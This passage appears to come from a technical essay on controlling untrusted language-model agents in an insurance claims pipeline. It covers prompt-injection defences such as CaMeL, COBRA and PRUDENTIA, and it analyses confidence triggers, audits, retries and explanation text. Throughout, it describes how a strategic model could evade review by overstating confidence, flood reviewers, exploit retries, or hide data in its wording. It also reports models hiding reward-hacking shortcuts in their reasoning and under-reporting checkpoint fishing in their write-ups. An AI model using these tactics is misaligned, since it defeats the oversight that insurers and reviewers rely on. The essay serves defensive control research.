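COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's success on harmless tasks. The third row is good evidence that the limits stopped the attacks, since most of them succeeded without the limits. The zero still depends on the planner writing the right limits. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared the planner's limits with ones they had written by hand for 30 cases, 28 were right, one was too strict and one would have let an unauthorised operation through.

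How much the model can still influence also depends on how finely the code can distinguish requests. On WASP, another benchmark, COBRA faced 21 attacks. Without a description of each site's operations, it could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, and 14 attacks that stayed on a permitted site succeeded. With descriptions, it stopped those 14 and 5 that went to other sites. The remaining 2 changed only the meaning of free text in a permitted comment, which no fixed rule about requests can catch.

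The effect on ordinary work varied with the models. The figures below are for 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each.

| Perception model | Alone | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

UI-TARS gained because GPT-5 did its planning. The other two rows keep the model the same and show how much performance is lost when it plans without seeing the screen. Writing the limits added only about 9% to the tokens used with GPT-5 and UI-TARS.

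COBRA doesn't verify that a branch condition is true. Suppose a plan approves a claim if the form has a signature and rejects it otherwise. Limits on each branch can ensure that the agent acts on the right claim, but both branches are legitimate, so a perception model that misreports the signature still leads to the wrong decision. COBRA's planner is meant to detect such conditions and prompt the user before the task starts.

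Zingrillo and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks that lacked a value the agent needed, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the harmless versions. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. The insurer needs the second kind of permission, because it wants the form to determine the payment. If it supplied the values itself, a person would have to read all 10,000 forms.

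### When one agent instructs another

A fixed plan bounds the model's choices only if nothing downstream can write a new plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows how this can fail when several agents each run CaMeL. In its test, one agent reads job applications from a database, a coordinating agent has them summarised, and a third agent sends the summary to a colleague. The coordinator includes the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which treats those instructions as its user's request. An attacker's sentence in the database therefore reaches the model that writes the third agent's plan, and the resulting plan also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

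The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data. The coordinator's instruction can't depend on anything a tool returned. Values returned by tools are passed in variables, and the next agent's planner receives only the variables' names. Averaged over five models, with 949 attacks on each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but every attack in that 0.2% had crossed between agents by the route multi-CaMeL blocks.

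On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues state that untrusted data can still select among existing branches, including which instruction the next agent receives. This is consistent with multi-CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted data can't add new paths, but it violates the noninterference property that Garby and colleagues prove for LLMbda. Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's failure to track some implicit flows, so a program could in principle build an instruction out of branches that depend on untrusted data.

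### Taking the choice away from the model

In the roster example, the first of the three remedies is for the insurer to add a rule that gives Saturday to whoever has gone longest without one. In the other two, trusted code makes the choice.

| Remedy | Rosters open to the model | Who works on Saturdays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | Whoever the model picks | None |
| Saturday rule | 30 | Each person in turn | Someone has to write and defend the rule |
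| Code takes the first roster in alphabetical order | 0 | Always Cal | Code has to find the roster, and the bias is permanent |
| Code draws from all 90 at random | 0 | Each person about a third of the time | Code has to search, and auditors need a record of the draw |

A tighter specification reduces the model's choices but often leaves some. Under the Saturday rule, the model still decides who works on the other five days. Jaeger and Hardin point out that requiring the list of accounts to be sorted would close the leak they describe, but they consider complete specifications impractical as a general way to protect secrets. No procedure can decide in every case whether a specification is complete. Even a complete specification covers only the result, so a program could still convey information through its running time.

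A canonical choice is one that trusted code makes by a fixed rule. It works well where the variation is harmless. The code can sort the list of accounts after the model returns it, which removes the model's ordering. For the roster, though, the alphabetical rule gives Ana Monday and Tuesday, Ben Wednesday and Thursday, and Cal Friday and Saturday, every week. The code could instead rotate the names by week number, a trusted input, so that each person works every third Saturday.

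If the code draws at random from all the rosters the checker accepts, the probability of each roster depends only on the staffing rules. If the code instead draws from ten rosters the model proposes, the model can propose ten that all keep Ana's Saturdays free. The same is true if the code picks the cheapest of the ten.

A random draw can still be unfair to individuals. Demeulemeester and colleagues studied kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors, and where many solutions can achieve the largest number of transplants. In 30 of the 50 largest cases, drawing approximately uniformly from these solutions gave the worst-off patient less than 5% of the best chance of a transplant that any lottery could have guaranteed everyone. Another lottery puts the patients in random order and lets each in turn rule out the solutions that leave them out, unless no others remain.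 It always gave the worst-off patient at least 40% of that best guaranteed chance.

The random ordering, the better lottery, was also much faster than the uniform draw. In the largest cases, finding one solution took 0.03 seconds on average and the random ordering took 0.05, plus about a second of preparation. The uniform draw took 116 seconds because the code first has to list the solutions. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) combines fairness with unpredictability in selecting citizens' panels. Organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection, and the algorithm makes the draw as random as those chances allow.

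Plans can similarly be restricted by writing fewer branches. Foerster and colleagues also tested a simpler planner whose plans averaged 11.3 branches. With three attempts, it completed 11 of 60 tasks, compared with 35 for the planner that averaged 39.7 branches. The simpler planner also lacked instructions and a tool for checking the screen, so the number of branches explains only part of the gap. Still, an agent that can't see the screen needs fallbacks, and each fallback that depends on a model's report gives that model another choice.

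Choosing by a fixed rule or at random suits the roster because the insurer would be content with many of the 90 results. For the payment, either method would remove the model's influence but pay most claimants the wrong sum, because the checker accepts any amount up to the cap and only one amount is right for a given claim.

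## Confidence values, escalation triggers and retries

The insurer's checker can't determine whether the right payment is £150 or £900, so the insurer relies on reviewers to catch wrong amounts. In this pipeline, the escalation trigger sends reviewers only the claims with a confidence value below 90. The model writes that value, so it can keep a claim from being reviewed by reporting 90 or higher.

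Suppose the model overstates 300 of the year's 10,000 claims, and the reviewers have time for 1,000.

| Confidence the model reports | Claims sent to review | Overstated claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on the 300 overstated claims, 95 on the rest | 300 | 300 |
| 95 on every claim | 0 | 0 |
| 60 on every claim | 10,000 | 300 |
| 95 on the overstated claims, 60 on 1,000 correct ones | 1,000 | 0 |

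The model avoids review in the second row and overloads the reviewers in the third. The behavior in the last row does the most damage, because the reviewers are fully occupied and never find a mistake. A manager reading the reviewers' reports might conclude that the model is too cautious and lower the threshold.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype that uses rules like this. The prototype filters out extractions with a confidence below 0.7 and uses combined scores to decide which claims people should check first. The paper also recommends regular audits against samples that experts have read. These audits don't rely on the model's own score.

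### The reject option and learning to defer

Passing doubtful cases to a person makes sense if the probabilities are right. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is correct, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of rejecting the case, which here means sending it to a reviewer. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, so the system should accept when

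(1 − *p*)*E* ≤ *R*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*.

If a review costs £20 and a wrong payment costs £200, the threshold is 90%. If a wrong payment costs £800, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty. Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person would do on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the most accurate rule defers when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. For example, if a scan is badly smudged, the model might be right 70% of the time and a reviewer 60%, so the model should handle the claim despite its low confidence.

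Both rules depend on the real probability that an answer is correct, but the insurer's checker has only the number the model reports, which may be mistaken or chosen to get a claim past review.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its answers at each stated confidence are right that often, so that 90% of its answers at 90% confidence are correct. Several groups measured this in 2026:

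- Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.
- Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding models estimate whether a change written by the same model would work.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models about invented finance and insurance documents.
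- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model choose 100 open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling.

| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
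| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Sánchez, answers at 90 or above | GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Sánchez, answers at 90 or above | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The last gap is partly due to selection, since choosing problems for their high estimates tends to pick out overestimates. The two rows from Sánchez cover questions where the models received only the relevant documents. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above, so a threshold of 90 would have sent none of them to review, although 21 were wrong. With Fable 5, the same threshold would have sent 26 answers to review, including 8 of the 13 wrong ones.

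Sánchez's scoring program rejected some correct answers because of how the models wrote them, which inflated the error count. When the models had to search a larger set of documents, 72% of the wrong answers across all six models had a confidence of at least 80. A provisional rescoring reduced that share to about half.

The Brier score also measures calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On four-choice questions, guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, which scored from 0.103 to 0.367. Five did worse than random guessing, and the best two matched a human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

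A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true belief. This encourages honest confidence values if the forecaster's goal is a good score, but a worse score won't stop an untrusted model from misstating its confidence to get a £900 payment through.

Better prompts can reduce unintentional errors in a model's stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that explaining what each range of the confidence scale means improved calibration in every model tested, with no loss of accuracy in the newest flagship models. More reasoning has a less consistent effect. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on one of Michael and colleagues' tests, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference to overconfidence in agents on long tasks. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition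 for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but needs recalibrating before use as a probability.

A model's stated confidence can also change independently of its internal estimate of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two are encoded in nearly unrelated directions in models' internal activity, and that altering this activity could raise or lower stated confidence. Adjusting stated confidence to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer renting a model over the internet usually lacks.

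Some systems use the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text instead of asking it to state its confidence. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses the confidence of the least certain field on each page as the confidence for the whole page. With a threshold of 0.99, only 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed contained an error. This is a good result for accidental errors, but an untrusted model determines those probabilities too.

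### Why average guarantees don't bind a strategic model

Perfect calibration would not solve the insurer's problem. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 95 on all 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated and no claim goes to review, but it can still choose which 500 claims to get wrong. If it turns each of those from a £150 claim into a £900 payment, the insurer loses £375,000.

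Conformal methods offer a more formal guarantee. They use cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted results below a target *α*. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examines a common version, which picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + errors among accepted cases) / (1 + number of accepted cases) ≤ *α*.

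For example, with 9 errors in 199 accepted cases, adding one to each count gives 10/200, which meets a 5% target. The rule keeps the expected error rate on new cases within the target if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

Real documents break this condition even without an adversary. Gurram used 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, and found three problems:

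- Fields on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, so the sample contains only about half as much evidence as its size suggests.
- Fitting a complex scoring model and setting its threshold on the same data gave 12.7% errors against a target of 10%, and missed the target in 95% of random splits of the data.
- If many fields have the same score, a threshold must accept or reject them all together, which may leave no usable threshold.

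After repairs, the practical version accepted 31.8% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half the splits. The strictest version, whose assumptions best fit real documents, accepted only 6% of fields.

If an untrusted model can distinguish the test claims from later ones, perhaps by the dates on the forms, it can behave well until the insurer has set the threshold and then stop. The test claims and later claims are then no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

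If the model can't tell calibration claims from live ones and follows one fixed rule on both, the guarantee on its error rate can hold even if the model is hostile. But the guarantee limits only the average share of errors. With a 5% target and 8,000 automatic payments, about 400 could still be wrong, and the model could concentrate those errors on the claims where overpayment is largest.

### What a trigger depends on

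The insurer could use several other triggers instead of stated confidence. The table shows what an untrusted model could do about each.

| Trigger | Can the model keep a wrong payment from review? | Can it flood the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence below 90 | Yes | Yes |
| A second model disagrees | Only if the second model gives the same wrong figure | Yes |
| Data labelled U | No | No, but every claim goes to review anyway |
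| Payment above £500 | Yes, by keeping it at £500 or less | Yes |
| Random draw | No, if the draw is hidden from it | No |

Disagreement between models is a common trigger for escalation. In *MADP* (2026), a document-processing pipeline, several models can read the same page, and any disagreement sends the value to a person. In Sánchez's test, though, models tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that any of the six models got wrong, at least four models failed on 47% under the original scoring and 14% under the provisional rescoring. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether they would succeed at coding tasks before attempting them. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

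Asking the same model several times is weaker still. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* that repeated queries miss systematic errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Their system, developed at the Singaporean bank OCBC, adds evidence from outside the model. It checks whether a separate text reader reads the same value, whether the value is where that field usually appears, whether totals add up and whether a second model agrees.

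With a target error rate of at most 10%, the system could automatically approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields using the models' own confidence, compared with 49% to 72% using the combined score. An untrusted model could still pick a wrong figure printed elsewhere on the form.

A payment limit caps the size of errors that escape review, but it doesn't prevent errors. On the £150 claim, the model can overpay by at most £350 without review.

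The insurer can combine triggers and send a claim to review if any of them fires. The model then has to get past all of them to avoid review, but it can still overload the reviewers by setting off a single trigger on many claims. The insurer should therefore reserve some review time for triggers the model can't set off, such as random checks, so that a flood of low-confidence claims doesn't crowd them out.

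### PRUDENTIA and label-based review

Labels can also determine when an agent needs a person's approval. Many agents ask before every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES that asks only when the labels on an action violate the policy.

An agent's dependence on people is measured in two ways. For a run *τ*, let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls that break the policy.

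- **Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load** is the sum of *v*(*τ*) over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@*k***, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*.

Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, with 0, 1 and 4 calls that break the policy. Its HITL load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited interventions, TCR@∞, is 75%.

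FIDES enforces its policies without telling the planning model about them. PRUDENTIA makes three changes:

1. The model sees the labels and the policy for each tool, so it can plan actions that need no approval.
2. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted data, the model is expected to call a planning tool that makes it explain why and list the actions it intends to take next.
3. When it opens the variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. The conversation then stays trusted.

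If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The model can also open the variable without endorsement, which avoids an endorsement request if it plans no consequential actions afterwards. In one run, the task was to count the user's appointments and find a password-reset link, so the model completed it without requesting endorsement or any other intervention.

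Kolluri and colleagues tested the agents on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and averaged the figures over five runs. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call.

| Model | Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
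| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | Basic | 48.6 | 32.8% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 19.2 | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Adding labels and policy checks to the basic agent reduced its HITL load by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 without changing how many tasks it completed. PRUDENTIA had the lowest load with every model except GPT-4o, where FIDES had the lowest load and completed more tasks without help. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one intervention for every ten tasks it completed. An agent can lower its HITL load by failing tasks that need approval, so the load should be read alongside the completion rate.

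PRUDENTIA also needed no interventions on WASP, a browser benchmark, and no attacks succeeded. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. WASP's tasks are to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent can do them without reading untrusted text.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assume a person would approve the calls needed for an ordinary task and stop any that result from an injection. HITL load therefore measures how often the agent asks for approval, not how well people answer.

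The labels determine when an action needs approval, so an outside attacker can't switch the check off. The model still chooses which data to open and whether to ask for one endorsement or several approvals. Kolluri and colleagues trust the planning model, so leaving it these choices is reasonable in their threat model. But an untrusted planner could get a harmless email endorsed and then make payments that weren't in the email. Labelling all model output U would prevent this, but reviewers would have to check all 10,000 claims.

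### Random audits

A random audit is the only trigger in the table that the model can neither avoid nor set off, and that still leaves most claims automatic. Suppose the insurer independently selects each automatic payment for audit with probability *p*. If the model makes *k* wrong payments, the probability that they all escape is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

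1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Audit rate | 10 wrong payments | 50 wrong payments | 100 wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

If the insurer randomly audits 2% of its 10,000 payments a year, it checks about 200 and has an 87% chance of catching at least one of 100 wrong ones. If the model makes only one wrong payment, there is a 98% chance that the payment goes unaudited. Random audits are therefore good at exposing a pattern of wrong payments but poor at stopping a single large theft, which a payment limit handles better.

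The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong payment, which may require the original receipts or a call to the plumber as well as the scan. It also assumes that the model can't predict the draw. Auditing every fiftieth claim would fail if the model could work out the pattern from the claim numbers. The insurer should make the draw only once per claim, after the checker has accepted an output. If each retry led to a new draw, a model that could tell when it had been selected might return malformed output to get another draw.

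Audits also estimate the error rate better than the model's stated confidence does. If 200 randomly selected payments contain no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below about 1.5%. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this bound doesn't require the claims to be exchangeable, because the insurer picks the payments at random. The bound covers only the period sampled, so the insurer has to keep auditing.

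### Failing, stalling and retrying

An untrusted model can also affect a claim by producing nothing usable. Termination-insensitive guarantees, such as the main theorem that Garby and colleagues prove, allow this. A simple program, adapted from an example by Askarov and Myers, shows what they permit:

```
publish("start")
while secret == 0:
    wait()
publish("end")
```

Anyone who sees "end" learns that the secret isn't 0, so a strict definition of noninterference rejects the program. A termination-insensitive definition accepts it, because the second message is the same whenever it appears and reveals only that the program got that far. The equivalent for integrity is a payment whose amount doesn't depend on the model, but which the model can prevent by stalling.

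One such leak per run may be tolerable, but retries can multiply it. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, which tracks labels only inside its interpreter. If a run fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter gets a new program from the model and runs it with clean labels. A secret can determine whether the policy blocks a run, in which case the outcome reveals one bit. Each new run can depend on a different bit, so ten runs are enough to reveal any number up to 1,023. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the leak, but this provides no formal guarantee.

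RANDORI avoids the problem because it retries only while practising on made-up data. This also prevents a retry from repeating an action the failed run had already taken, such as a payment. The insurer can prevent double payments more simply by having the bank accept only one payment per claim number.

Retries also give wrong answers more chances to pass an imperfect test. Suppose the insurer adds a test that catches 95% of wrong amounts, and the checker asks the model again after each rejection. If the model gives a wrong amount every time and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that one gets through in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

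| Attempts | Chance that a wrong amount passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |

The insurer allows three retries after the first query, so the model gets four attempts. The risk is lower if the model repeats an amount that the test always catches, and higher if the error message shows the model what to change.

The insurer should therefore retry only when the output is malformed, using a fixed message that gives no details. An amount that fails an accuracy check should go straight to a reviewer. This makes it slightly easier for the model to flood the reviewers, but an untrusted model could already do that by returning four malformed outputs in a row.

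A deadline limits stalling by sending the claim to a reviewer if the checker has accepted nothing within an hour. The model could still speed up or delay a payment within that hour, but most of those delays have no effect if the insurer makes all its payments in one nightly batch. A deadline can't make an untrusted model produce usable output, so the insurer also needs a plan for a day when every claim goes to the reviewers.

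## Explanation text that no checker reads

The insurer's checker uses the model's category, amount and confidence, but it only confirms that the explanation is present. Because the code never reads the explanation, two runs that lead to automatic payment and differ only in that field pay the same sum. The explanation can still influence any person or program that reads it later.

### Where the text goes

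If the insurer copies the explanation into the decision letter, shows it to reviewers and saves it with the claim, the explanation has at least six destinations.

| Destination | What the text could change there |
|---|---|
| The customer | Whether the claimant appeals, and what they think the policy covers |
| The reviewer | Whether the reviewer approves the amount |
| Another model, such as a chatbot for claimants | What that model writes or does |
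| A memory store | How a model treats the same claimant's next claim |
| Logs | What an engineer concludes about an error |
| Training data | How the insurer's next model reads claims |

When another model reads the text, it can treat it as an instruction, as happened when Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent pass a summary to the next. A memory store can delay the effect until a later session. In a scenario by Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast, then includes it in an operations report that someone requests three days after the session ends. A tracker that discards its labels at the end of each session can't connect the two events.

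Paraphrasing also hides the origin of text. In another scenario, a web page contains an instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded in an analyst's style. The memo reveals the diagnosis without repeating any phrase from the page, so a search for copied words finds nothing.

The insurer could make the same mistake with a saved explanation. If the model writes "claimant has already proved ownership" and a later program reads this as part of the claimant's history, the insurer has in effect endorsed the statement by saving it, though nobody explicitly approved it. When training its next model on past claims, the insurer may similarly treat explanations that persuaded reviewers as good examples, whether or not they were true.

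### How much a paragraph can carry

If amounts run from £0 to £900, the three checked fields (category, amount and confidence) allow 8 × 901 × 101 = 728,008 combinations. An honest explanation with 20 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "shows" or "gives", has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions with the same meaning. The choice among them could encode all three fields, and a reader would notice nothing odd.

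A model that may also change the meaning of the text can send far more messages. There are 27⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 letters and spaces, a number with 716 digits. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many readable ones for any checker to list. Halving the permitted length roughly halves the capacity in bits, which leaves enough for a great many messages. A filter for forbidden phrases blocks some messages but lets the model choose other wording. A second model could rewrite the text and scramble any code hidden in the wording, but it would normally preserve a false claim, and its own output is also untrusted.

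How much of this capacity matters depends on the reader. A program built to decode the text can recover every hidden bit. A reviewer might only be able to approve or refuse a payment, but the model can use the whole paragraph to argue for one of those choices.

### What agent defences leave to the reader

FIDES and CaMeL both build on a design Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans without seeing untrusted text, and only a quarantined model without tools may read that text. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the user reads a summary that the quarantined model wrote and the privileged model had displayed without reading.

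Willison acknowledges that a summary could persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website, and that "producing convincing language is the core competency of any LLM". Links and images can also leak private data, because their addresses can contain it. Displaying an image is enough to send its address to whoever runs the server. Willison would therefore allow links only to approved sites and control image addresses just as tightly. The insurer can go further and display explanations as plain text, with no working links or images. This prevents the automatic leak, but an explanation could still persuade the user to disclose private data.

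CaMeL leaves the same gap. Foerster and colleagues write that "control flow integrity does not prevent data-flow manipulation", meaning that fixing the actions in advance doesn't stop untrusted content from changing the values those actions use. Policies can restrict who receives a value, but a summary sent to a permitted recipient may comply with all of them and still be false.

### How explanations affect readers

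An explanation might be harmless if it helped readers spot wrong answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations do this, using a classifier that labelled beer reviews as positive or negative. The explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. Each condition had about 100 people, who each labelled 50 reviews.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
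| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People alone | 82% |
| People who saw the classifier's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the explanation | 88% |

The explanation made no significant difference to people's accuracy overall, but it made them more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct label and found out after each review whether they had been right, so they had good reason to be careful.

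The same pattern appeared with 20 law-school admission questions, which the AI answered correctly 65% of the time. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in a consistent tone and length. The insurer's model could likewise write a tidy argument for £150 or for £900.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) stud
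ies the wording of explanations from language models. The 301 participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models' accuracy on the questions ranged from 50% to 63%.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty at one of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the expressed certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

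Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard and may account for some of the overestimation. Most participants also lacked expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, whereas a claims reviewer can consult the scan. The effect of length should still concern the insurer, because an untrusted model can mislead a reviewer with the same wording that an honest model can use to help the reviewer judge its answers.

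*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measures the damage directly. It defines false trust as

(answers judged correct that are actually wrong) / (all answers judged correct).

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a reviewer accepts 80 payments and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. Participants had a stake in judging correctly. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations both led them to accept more answers. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave the answer's merits and faults. Asking for both sides is therefore a sensible precaution against honest mistakes, but it protects less against an untrusted model, which would write both sides and could choose a weak objection.

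Deliberately misleading text can persuade people as well as honest text. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could move average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

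Arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the misleading conversation. But conversations about doubtful public claims differ from a paragraph beside a scanned form. A correction also requires someone to discover the error, and by then the insurer may have paid.

An explanation may change how sure a reviewer is without changing their decision. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, where a person reverses their position, from a belief shift, where they become more or less sure of it. A reviewer whose confidence that a payment is right rises from 60% to 85% has not switched, but may no longer bother to ring the plumber.

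### When the text does not describe what the model did

The checker cannot confirm that an explanation records how the model reached its answer, though readers often assume it does. Training can make the explanation differ from that process. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which the model's written reasoning was accidentally subject to a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task.

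Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on the model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the text would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

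This was one small run, and no production model came from it. But in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. An insurer could create the same pressure by accident if reviewers gave low marks to explanations that admitted doubt and the insurer trained the model on those marks. The model might then learn to make the same guess without admitting doubt.

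Text can also mislead by omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. When progress stalled, both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

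Both write-ups also described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have confirmed most of the sentences and still been misled. Epoch AI's researchers found the problem by examining the experiments and transcripts. The insurer should likewise use the scan and the checker's log to investigate errors, and treat the model's explanation as a lead at most.

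### Templates, quotations, reason codes and silence

The insurer can narrow the channel by replacing free text with something its code controls. Each replacement takes something away from the reader.

| What the reader gets | What the model still chooses | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Wording, emphasis and omissions | Nothing |
| A checked quotation | Which passage to show | The model's reasons, and the context around the passage |
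| One of 16 reason codes | The code | Detail, and any reason not on the list |
| A template filled by code | Nothing beyond the checked fields | Why the model chose those values |
| No text | Nothing | Any account of the decision |

**Checked quotations.** If claims arrived as digital text, code could confirm that a quoted passage appears in the claim. The insurer's claims are scans, so this check would need a separate text reader, whose mistakes would also matter. It is simpler for the model to output a position on the page and for the code to show the reviewer that part of the image. A form with 100 lines has 5,050 possible continuous blocks of lines, so the model's choice of block can carry about 12 bits of information.

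The reviewer then sees the claimant's own figure instead of the model's description of it. But the model can show a genuine subtotal and leave out the line below it that subtracts a refund. It can also select a passage that a hostile claimant wrote to influence the reviewer. Showing the whole form alongside the passage reduces the first problem but gives the reviewer more to read.

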